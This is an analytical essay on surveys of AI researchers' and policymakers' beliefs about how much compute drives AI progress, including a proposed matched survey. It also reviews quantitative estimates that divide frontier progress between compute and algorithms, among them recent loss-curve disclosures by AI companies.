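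Some of the gap is probably an artifact. People who don't know what others think tend to guess near the middle, and the true answer of 17% was in the lowest range, so every wrong guess was too high. Michael and colleagues mention this pull towards 50% as a possible explanation for their results.

But guessing near the middle can't explain all of the error. About half of the respondents agreed that explicit representations of language structure, such as grammar, would be necessary for some important problems, and about half said the same of strong assumptions designed by experts. Guesses near the middle would have been right for both. Instead, the predictions were 12 to 19 points too low, again because respondents overestimated their colleagues' belief in scale. The misperception was therefore real, though perhaps smaller than the 30-point gap suggests.

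Michael and colleagues suggest reading the survey answers as something between sincere beliefs and signals about which camp a person belongs to. Among statements from different parts of the survey, the two most strongly correlated (0.43) were "there is too much focus on scale" and "private firms have too much influence." A professor who resents the big companies may object to scale partly because those companies pursue it.

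### Using the same design with officials

This design would suit a comparison of officials and researchers, because it can distinguish disagreement between the groups from ignorance of each other's views. Officials and researchers would say whether they agree with the same statement, such as "a leading laboratory with half its compute would make progress about half as fast," then predict what share of each group agrees.

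If 70% of officials and 30% of researchers agree with a statement, an ordinary survey would report only the 40-point gap. But if the officials predict that 65% of researchers agree, they have misjudged the researchers' views, and a briefing on the results might change their minds. If they predict 30%, a briefing would achieve little, because they already know that most researchers disagree with them and have some reason for not adopting the researchers' view. They may think that researchers are biased towards work they enjoy, or they may trust other evidence more.

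The predictions about other officials would be useful too. Some policy staff told Musser they couldn't take his findings about immigration to their boss. Asking the bosses the same questions would have shown whether they held the views their staff expected.

Predictions also have right answers, so a survey could pay people for accuracy, which is hard to do with opinions. Vague wording also does less damage because, as Michael and colleagues point out, it affects both the actual and the predicted percentages, so the two can still be compared. This holds only if both groups read the statement the same way. An official who thinks of compute as data centers and a researcher who thinks of it as a budget for experiments could misjudge each other's views without disagreeing. The survey would also have to specify which researchers it means, since staff at frontier companies may well differ from researchers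 who publish conference papers.

The AI Impacts surveys included a looser question of this kind. In 2023, 671 people said how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when AI would outperform humans at every task. Only 10% said "a lot," even though the forecasts varied enormously. This suggests that researchers underestimate the disagreement in their field, but an answer like "a lot" can't be scored for accuracy as a percentage like 47% can.

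### How the wording changes the answer

The best evidence on wording comes from experiments that randomly assign people to different versions of a question. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when they would be able to do every occupation. The two should arrive at about the same time, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. Answers also depended on whether people were asked for a year or a probability. For the first milestone, those asked for the year by which it would have a 50% chance gave answers averaging 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years.

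The surveys that asked about compute differ in their respondents, dates and wording, so nobody can say exactly how much of the variation in their answers comes from each. But a single researcher could produce most of that variation without changing her mind. Suppose she believes the square-root formula above, in which compute and researchers matter equally.

Asked whether compute is *necessary*, she says yes, because the formula gives no progress without it. Hardly anyone would disagree, so her answer doesn't help an official decide whether to buy more.

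She says compute is not sufficient, because progress also needs people. (The formula is too harsh here, since scaling laws show that larger models improve even when the method stays the same.) The NLP statement about scale was also a claim of sufficiency, and a very demanding one, because it covered "any important" problem. Someone who expected scale to solve 95% of them would have to disagree. The statements about language structure and expert design were much easier to agree with, since structure and design only had to be necessary for "some" problems. The 17% and 50% figures therefore don't show that NLP researchers considered language structure more important than scale.

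A survey published in 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, also asked whether scaling up current approaches would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most of what people can. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought this unlikely or very unlikely. A person could give that answer and still think that compute had driven most of the progress so far.

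If a researcher thinks compute is tied with other inputs as the most important, her choice will depend on details such as how the survey divides up the options. Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. They offered a single option for "hardware and data scaling" and separate ones for algorithms, data collection and labeling, and problem formulation. Problem formulation won with 33%, though only 12% had predicted that it would, and respondents had expected scaling to be the favorite. Like the preference for algorithms in CSET's survey, the result may partly reflect what researchers enjoy doing. The question was also about where advances will originate, and a new formulation might need a great deal of compute before it worked.

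Under the formula, four times as much compute doubles the speed of progress, so she would join the 51.2% who thought that unlimited compute would at least double it. With half as much compute, she would expect progress to be 29% slower. These answers make compute sound important, even though she also said that it isn't sufficient and didn't put it first.

If CSET then asked the researcher how she would spend a larger budget, the formula could not predict her answer, because she might have idle chips and no students, or students but no chips for them.

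The "what if" questions are the most useful for policy, because a policy changes the amount of something, but they are also the hardest to answer. An official considering export controls would want to know the effect of a specific cut in compute for specific companies over a few years. The scenarios of "unlimited" compute and "half as much over the past decade" are both very different from that.

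### What AI's later record tests

AI has advanced much faster than most of these researchers expected. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. That date moved only one year earlier in the 2022 survey, to 2060, but by the fall of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it had moved to 2047.

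Such a large revision in little more than a year is a good reason to distrust researchers' forecasts of how fast AI will progress. Grace and colleagues had warned that their respondents were experts in AI, not in forecasting. But the error is weak evidence about compute, because someone who credited all progress to algorithms could have made the same mistake.

AI's continued progress also counts against anyone who rejected scaling because they expected AI to stall. We can't tell from the 76% in the AAAI survey or the 83% who disagreed with the NLP statement how many respondents expected that. They rejected the claim that existing methods plus scale would be enough, which AI companies have never tested because they changed their methods while adding compute. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5, so larger final runs can't fully explain why models have improved.

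A strict test would keep the methods of 2022 and add only compute and data. Even then, people could argue about what counts as an "established existing technique." Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, is decades old, but companies have found new ways to apply it to language models. Enthusiasts and sceptics of scale can disagree about whether this is the same approach made larger or a new idea that scaling needed.

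The claim about language structure has probably held up worst. Language models have become far more capable without the explicit representations of grammar and meaning that half of the NLP respondents thought necessary. The claim could still be true, since it requires only one important problem that needs such representations, but there is little sign of the return to linguistics that many respondents seemed to expect. In a related prediction, 61% thought that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the past 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science.

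Another 30% expected an "NLP winter" by 2032, in which funding and jobs would fall to half their peak or less. Spending has risen sharply so far, though it could still crash.

The record doesn't show whether the field focused too much on scale. The success of large models is evidence against the view that scale was a dead end, but some of the 72% may have thought that companies would scale up anyway and that academics should work on something else. Most respondents (82%) expected industry to produce the most widely cited papers of the next decade, so many of the people who complained about scale did not expect it to fail and could make the same complaint today.

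## How officials' beliefs about AI and compute have been measured

A search found no survey that asked government officials the questions about compute that CSET and others put to researchers, though one may exist. Claims about what policymakers believe, including CSET's claim that a compute-first narrative dominated policy, therefore rest mostly on laws, budgets and speeches. These are weak evidence of belief, because an official may restrict chips without thinking that chips matter most. Nobody appears to have measured whether officials overrate compute, though they may well do so.

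In the AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026), 64% of 1,023 likely US voters wanted to restrict advanced chip sales when national security requires it, while 25% preferred to maximize exports. But voters could choose between these policies without having any opinion on how AI improves.

### What a policy says about its author's beliefs

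The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, calls advanced compute "essential to the AI era" and treats denying it to adversaries as a matter of national security. Hardly any researcher would disagree that compute is essential. The quoted statement doesn't rank compute against talent or algorithms, so it can't show that the administration overrates compute.

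The decision to restrict chips also doesn't show whether officials think compute matters more than talent. An official might think that halving a rival country's AI talent would slow its progress by 40%, while halving its compute would slow it by only 20%. But she might also believe that an export rule could halve the rival's compute, while she could remove at most a tenth of its talent, which would slow it by perhaps 8%. She should then choose the export rule, and so should an official who thinks compute matters more.

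People can also share a belief about compute and support opposite policies. According to MoFo Tech's *AI Trends for 2026*, the Trump administration permitted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, opposed the decision and introduced a bill to have Congress review licenses for such sales. Mast may think compute matters more than the administration thinks it does, or they could agree about that and disagree about whether a ban would push China to make better chips of its own, or about how much the sales are worth to American companies.

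Speeches and testimony come closer to stating a belief, but they need careful reading. In testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) named talent, capital, energy, data and compute as factors in the competition between the United States and China, then said that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute." He said that frontier AI increasingly rewards scale, which fits the compute-first view, but also that China is strong in many of the other factors and far behind in chips. If both countries have excellent engineers, talent could account for most of their progress and still not decide which of them leads. Testimony is also poor evidence of what the senators who heard it thought.

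Even people who follow policy closely have disagreed about what officials emphasize. In 2023, CSET criticized the compute-first narrative, while the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, wrote in *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* that data, algorithms and skills received significant attention in policy circles and compute received comparatively less. They may have differed because the OECD was writing about many countries' national AI strategies and CSET mainly about Washington. Each also had some reason to notice neglect of the input it favored. CSET had already recommended putting talent first, and the co-chairs of the OECD's expert group included an executive from Nvidia, which sells AI chips.

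The OECD also ran an online survey for its report. It discussed the preliminary results in a chapter on how to define and measure compute, not how much compute contributes to AI progress.

### Surveys that reached officials

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, has surveyed people much closer to national decisions than most pollsters can reach. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports answers from 111 people to more than 70 questions, collected between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' experience. They included retired generals and former under secretaries. Nearly a third of the 350 people IST invited took part. The response rate for CSET's survey of researchers was under 2% if CSET wrote to everyone on its lists.

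The sample is still not representative. IST found respondents through its professional networks and other respondents' suggestions, so people already interested in AI risk were probably more likely to take part. The report also groups together current officials, former officials, and some academics and technologists who have never worked in government. Of the respondents with government experience, 9%, or about nine people, had worked at the Commerce Department, which administers the chip export controls. That is far too few to draw conclusions about the officials who run those controls, and IST did not ask about them.

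None of the survey's 58 findings concerns compute's contribution to AI progress or the effects of restricting chips. Respondents mostly answered questions about threats, timelines, warfare and regulation. The heading of the closest finding calls data architecture the binding technical constraint, "more than compute or talent." But the question was about what would help or hinder the US military in adopting AI, so the answers don't show whether security officials overrate compute's role in AI progress. Databases that can't exchange information would hinder a military's adoption of AI regardless of what drives progress elsewhere.

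The heading is also stronger than the evidence under it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues based it on optional written answers, which they summarized with the help of language models and then checked themselves. They quote one person who ranked data architecture above talent and compute. They report in the preceding finding that the most common theme in the same answers was people, meaning a workforce that understands AI. Asking everyone to rank the same inputs would have been much more informative.

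Several survey respondents said that the government lacks the expertise to check what AI companies tell it, and that this makes policymakers too reliant on industry claims. If they are right, some of officials' beliefs about compute may come from chip and AI companies. This is a guess, since the respondents were talking about AI in general.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used a much better sampling method but surveyed officials with much less influence over compute. It drew random samples of elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents, and got 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Of these officials, 57% thought their local government was unlikely to have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel adequately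 informed to make such decisions.

One survey question, about hardware, was whether subsidies for making semiconductors and high-end AI hardware in the United States would benefit the country. Another, about talent, was on immigration reform for AI developers. Each official saw five of the fifteen policy questions, so roughly a third of the sample answered each one. On the subsidies, 27% were neutral, as were 34% on immigration reform. Republicans were less favorable to both.

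Answers to these two questions are a poor measure of whether officials think compute or talent matters more for AI. An official might support chip subsidies because a factory would bring jobs, or oppose immigration reform for reasons unrelated to AI. Interpreting the answers would require a follow-up question about what the official expected the policy to do for AI.

CSET surveyed researchers at about the same time as the first wave of the local survey, so the two groups could have answered identical questions within weeks of each other. Opinions about AI can change quickly. Agreement that the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74% between the two waves, which came before and after the release of ChatGPT. Someone who compared researchers in 2022 with officials in 2023 could therefore mistake a change over time for a difference between the groups.

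Forecasts are also hard to compare. The median respondent to the IST survey expected human-level AI by 2032, while the combined forecast in Grace and colleagues' survey of researchers was 2047. But the researchers answered in 2023, before two and a half years of rapid progress, and the two surveys described different milestones, so the gap doesn't show that security officials expect faster progress than researchers do.

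Surveys are scarce partly because senior officials are hard to recruit. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey report, said her institute had found this group "very difficult to reach in the past" (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

### Scoring statements and documents

When officials won't answer questions, researchers can study their public statements instead. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a project from January 2026, tried this for every member of the US Congress. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched the web for each member's statements on AI. Another, GPT-4o, scored the statements from 0 to 100 on how seriously the member took artificial general intelligence (AGI), how much they worried about human extinction, and how much competition with China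 drove their views. The author judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, and that most members of Congress had China in mind when they talked about AI.

There was no score for compute. The China score can't be used to measure beliefs about compute, because a member who worries about losing to China might think the solution is more engineers rather than more compute.

The author checked many of the quotes but only some of the scores, and calls the scores noisy. For 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, the search found no substantial quotes about AI. Those members still vote on chip bills, and they may well differ from colleagues who give speeches about AI. A commenter who works in politics warned that public statements are different from beliefs and recommended comparing the statements with votes. Votes would help to show whether a politician is sincere about a policy, but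 using them would again require inferring a belief about compute from a position on chips.

The whole project cost only about $300, though, and the author published the code. Someone could run it again with separate scores for whether a member says that compute matters most and whether they say that chips are the easiest thing to control. This would measure only what members say, but it would clearly be better than guessing their beliefs from their policies.

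Krafft, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice*, compared how researchers and the policy world define AI. They surveyed 98 AI researchers in May 2019 and 86 in July. Policymakers were harder to reach, so they used 40 documents instead. They sorted the definitions by whether they compared AI to humans or described how well a system reasons or achieves its goals. About two-thirds of the researchers surveyed in July preferred definitions based on reasoning or goals, while 57% of the definitions in the documents compared AI to humans. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

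The study usefully applied one classification to both groups, but its weakness is that it compared people with documents, and governments had written only some of those documents. Campaign groups and companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, wrote others, so a definition written by an AI company could count as the policy view. A document is also often a compromise among several authors, and may not match what any one of them thinks. A similar study of compute could find that policy papers discuss chips far more than researchers do and still show little about what the officials who read them believe.

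### Asking different groups the same questions

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the closest existing model for a better survey. The Forecasting Research Institute runs it and puts the same forecasting questions to AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of prediction). The panel shows that such different groups can answer the same questions, though policy researchers are not the same as serving officials.

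One survey wave, from late 2025, included a question about the total capacity of very large data centers in 2030, measured by the power they draw. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 92 gigawatts, the median superforecaster 86 and the median member of the public 83, compared with an estimated 36 in 2024. The groups largely agreed about how much computing capacity the world will build, but the question didn't cover how much AI progress that capacity will produce.

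Another advantage of forecasts is that events can prove them wrong. In the same survey wave, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed.

A dispute about another LEAP question shows how easily this kind of survey can go wrong. The question asked which of three scenarios would best fit AI in 2030: slow, moderate or rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, such as AI being able to handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Someone who expected AI to stall had no suitable option, and the choices might have nudged everyone towards higher forecasts.

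Connacher Murphy, an author of the LEAP report, replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower. He added that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. For software at least, progress in 2026 has made that scenario look much less ambitious than it did to Bouchard. The objection to the survey's design still holds, because the options should cover what respondents might believe, even if those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

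The other objection was that the institute had reported a predicted share of panelists as a probability. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. These are different quantities. If a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and that everyone will recognize it if it happens, she expects the share choosing "rapid" to be either 0% or 100%, so her best single guess is 0% rather than 30%.

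Murphy defended the question by arguing that nobody can directly measure which scenario came true, so the institute needs a later vote to score forecasts against. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but not to call the answers probabilities. Bouchard notes that in December 2025 the institute changed its report to say that experts were predicting panelists' choices.

### A survey that officials and researchers could share

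A matched survey would put the same questions about compute to officials and researchers in the same few weeks, and have each group predict both groups' answers, as an extension of the NLP survey's method. Five questions might be enough:

| Subject | Question for both groups |
|---|---|
| Projects | If a typical university AI group received 20% more money, would it gain most by spending it on people, compute or data? |
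| Frontier progress | If a leading AI company had had half as much research compute over the past two years, what share of its actual progress would it have made? |
| Effect of controls | If the United States and its allies stopped selling advanced AI chips to a country, how much less compute would that country's leading AI company have two years later? |
| Importance | Which has contributed most to frontier progress since 2022: compute, algorithms, data or talent? |
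| Ease of restriction | Which of these four could a government most easily keep from a foreign company? |

The last two questions matter most for interpreting policy. If most officials answered "talent" to the question about importance and "compute" to the one about restriction, their chip policies would not be evidence that they overrated compute. If they answered "compute" to both while researchers put algorithms or talent first, the two groups would disagree about what drives progress. Comparing their answers about the effect of controls would show whether they also disagreed about smuggling and substitute chips, which officials may know more about.

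For numerical questions, respondents would predict the median answer in each group and give a range that they were 80% sure contained it. Asking for the range separately would avoid the confusion in LEAP between a predicted answer and the confidence behind it. The questions themselves should include a "don't know" option, since many officials feel poorly informed, and a high share of these answers would be a useful result. Half the respondents, chosen at random, could answer the importance question before any mention of China or export controls, to test whether those subjects make people rate compute more highly.

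The hardest part would be recruiting the right officials. The survey should draw names at random from lists of people who work on AI policy, such as congressional committee staff and civil servants in trade and science ministries, and report results for current and former officials separately. It would also need separate samples of academics and of researchers at frontier companies.

A survey comparing officials with academics wouldn't need to be enormous. With random samples of 111 officials and 400 academics, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 11 percentage points between the groups, so the survey could detect a large disagreement but not a subtle one. Five questions with two predictions each would also take much less time to answer than the IST survey, which its designers expected to take 30 to 50 minutes.

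Adding a few short-term forecasts would test the groups' judgment as well as compare it. For instance, both could predict how much a particular company's compute will grow in the next year and how much its models will improve on a fixed set of tests. A group that predicted the compute correctly but the improvement badly would have reason to doubt its beliefs about the link between the two.

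## Measuring how much of AI progress came from compute

Estimates published since 2024 suggest that more compute and better algorithms have contributed similar amounts to progress in frontier AI, with algorithms probably ahead in the past few years. These estimates are very uncertain, and better data would not remove all of the uncertainty, because the two contributions are hard to separate. Companies use compute to find better algorithms, and some of the best algorithms help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

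### Dividing the credit

Suppose a company uses four times as many FLOP to train its new model, and its methods have improved so much that it needs only a third as many FLOP for any given result. Its effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms, has then grown 12-fold. Because the two factors multiply, it makes no sense to say that one contributed 4 of the 12 and the other contributed 3. Logarithms solve this by turning the multiplication into addition. If physical compute grows k-fold a year and efficiency grows a-fold, then:

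algorithmic share of growth = ln a / (ln a + ln k)

Logarithms also suit the subject because each doubling of compute tends to raise a model's capabilities by roughly the same amount.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. The table therefore uses k = 4 with several values of a, and its shares are illustrations rather than measurements.

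| Yearly efficiency gain (a) | Yearly growth in effective compute | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 33% |
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 44% |
| 6-fold | 24-fold | 56% |
| 10-fold | 40-fold | 62% |
| 50-fold | 200-fold | 74% |

Algorithms account for more than half of the progress whenever algorithmic efficiency grows faster than compute. An official who attributes most of the progress to compute and a researcher who attributes most of it to algorithms may therefore disagree only about whether efficiency grows threefold or sixfold a year.

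The formula counts only the compute used in the training run. If a company trains its next model with as much compute as its last one, k is 1 and the formula attributes all the progress to algorithms, even if the company spent billions of dollars on the experiments that produced those algorithms.

### Estimates from past models

Much of the later work starts from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They assembled 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 for which they knew the number of parameters, the amount of training text, the date, and the loss on standard collections of text, mostly from Wikipedia. They then fitted a scaling law that included the date:

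loss = A / (N × e^(pt))^α + B / (D × e^(qt))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and t is the time in years since a starting date. The fit determines the other letters. If p and q were zero, a model from 2023 would do no better than a 2012 model of the same size trained on the same amount of text, and scale would explain all the progress. If they are positive, newer models perform as if they had more parameters and more training text than they do.

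Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore grew about 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. Over the whole period, according to Gundlach and colleagues, the efficiency gains add up to about 22,000-fold, while physical compute grew by about seven orders of magnitude. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute therefore accounted for about 62% of the combined growth.

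The fit assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. One of the paper's own authors describes this criticism in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and calls it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

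Predicting Wikipedia text is also very different from writing software or proving theorems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead. Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100%. To compare models over a longer period, the researchers combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. Their statistical model estimates a capability for each AI model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and predicts a score of 50% where the two are equal. Neighboring generations of models share some benchmarks, so the scale can compare GPT-4 with GPT-5 even where the two were tested on different ones.

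They then assumed that:

capability = s × ln(training FLOP) + b

The slope s is the benefit of extra compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of s comes from three families of Llama models, each trained by Meta in several sizes with the same recipe. The average slope was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match a year of that improvement through compute alone, a company would have needed e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times, as much compute. If compute grows fourfold a year (k = 4), better methods account for 56% of the progress.

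Their results also allow a rough check. Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year in total, so the 0.3 units from better methods were 54% of that increase.

The slope is the weak point because it is estimated from just 12 models. The two older Llama families imply that efficiency grew four- or fivefold a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold. Ho and his colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it. Across the three families, the estimates run from 1-fold, which would mean no algorithmic progress, to 50-fold. When the researchers instead followed the models with the best methods for their size, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate rose from sixfold to ninefold.

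Epoch AI's review found estimates of algorithmic progress from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. It says the evidence "looks pretty shoddy" but considers progress of several times a year likely, because different approaches all support that conclusion. Its best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. In the table above, that range corresponds to an algorithmic share of 33% to 74%. If that range is right, neither compute nor algorithms accounted for nearly all of the progress of the past few years, but the data don't support a much more precise conclusion.

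These estimates also miss some compute. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with about 3% of the training compute. The saving was possible only because Google had already used compute to train BERT, but it looks like algorithmic progress. Ho and his colleagues left distilled models out of their 2025 estimate for this reason. Compute for generating artificial training data causes the same problem, and outsiders rarely know how much a company used.

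### Algorithms that need scale

GPT-2 came out in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If efficiency had grown 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. A writer at Epoch AI finds this hard to believe, because their designs are not that different.

Gundlach and his colleagues at MIT trained small language models with well-known improvements removed, such as better training procedures and ways of encoding word order, to measure how much extra compute each model then needed. Together, these improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. Adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested brought the total to less than a factor of 100, far below the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

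They found most of the difference when they varied the amount of compute and compared the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with its predecessor, the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, which took larger runs. Extending these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023 (about 10^22 FLOP) gives a factor of 352 for the switch to Transformers. Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text adds a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these come to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that total comes from the first two changes, whose benefits depend on the amount of compute.

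This undermines the formula for dividing credit. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers, in which mixture-of-experts models are 1.1 times as efficient as ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company moves from an ordinary model at 10^20 FLOP to a mixture-of-experts model at 10^25, its effective compute rises 400,000-fold. If it changes the design first, the design contributes a factor of 1.1 and the added compute a factor of about 364,000. If it adds the compute first, the compute contributes a factor of 100,000 and the design a factor of 4. The final model is the same either way, so there is no correct answer to how much the design contributed.

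Measured algorithmic progress can continue even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute every year. The design's efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers.

These results come from very small experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's author points out that the calculation extends the trends across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Few people have studied how best to scale up LSTMs, so a better-tuned one might narrow the gap. The study also stops in 2023 and includes no experiments on training data. Perhaps because of these omissions, its estimate of about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023 is lower than most others.

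For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public model recipe and one public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. With 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvement in data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and improvement in model design over the same period was worth 3.7-fold. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives a total of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Most estimates count better data as "algorithmic progress," which is a misleading name if collecting and filtering text contributed more than inventing algorithms.

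Patel and Han think model design mattered mainly because it made very large runs possible, by preventing them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. They also suspect that careful data filtering helps small models most, since a large model has room to learn from mediocre text as well. So their 12 to 3.7 ratio may not hold at the frontier.

Scale probably doesn't explain all of the progress. An Epoch AI writer notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data was responsible. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months against their own recent methods. If they do, scale should have little effect on their figures, because little changes between measurements. It can have a larger effect when outsiders compare models from 2012 with models from 2023.

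Because gains from better algorithms depend on scale, small research groups have missed much of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10^16 FLOP, algorithms became perhaps 20 times as efficient over about a decade, less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware expected from Moore's law. A university that runs only small experiments might reasonably conclude that algorithms have improved slowly, while a frontier company sees efficiency gains in the thousands.

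### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Companies rarely reveal such figures. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki as saying the disclosure gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct token, averaged over all the tokens of a text it has not seen. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. If the probability were 25%, the loss would be 1.39.

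Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. At the faster rate, the typical probability given to the correct token rises by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Steady growth in compute would not produce this acceleration. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by about the same percentage, so the yearly reductions should gradually shrink.

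OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from better algorithms. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training FLOP, which is needed to separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years' worth of research at once and used the extra compute it had accumulated. If so, progress was unusually slow for two years and unusually fast afterwards, and some of the fall in loss came from compute that was used late. This seems at least as plausible as a sudden burst of discoveries.

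The measurement may also account for some of the change. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, so adding more or better code to the training data could lower the loss without making a model much better at other things. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens, though he doubts the shape of the curve is an artifact.

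Loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. By Mowshowitz's reading of the chart, GPT-5.2 had little advantage in loss over GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. But according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of benchmark results grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which companies train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

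Algorithms don't account for all of that difference. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and reasoning models need much more compute for each answer because they produce more text. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to about a 10-fold increase in pretraining compute, but "at substantially higher inference costs."

Anthropic responded with its own loss curve on December 4. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared but not their heights, because each company used its own data and units. In the accompanying post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. His judgment is notable because his 2020 scaling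 laws did much to persuade people that compute was decisive. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

Both statements can be true, because algorithmic progress can account for most of the improvement in models while depending on compute itself. A simple model that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes this precise:

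speed of software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

The exponents are close to those in the square-root formula used earlier to illustrate the survey answers. If a company trains two successive models with 5 × 10^25 FLOP each, but has four times as much research compute while developing the second, the formula for dividing credit attributes 100% of the improvement to algorithms because training compute has not grown. But under Greenblatt's model, the extra research compute made those algorithms arrive almost twice as fast (4^0.45 ≈ 1.9). The model also implies that halving a company's research compute would slow its software progress by about 27%.

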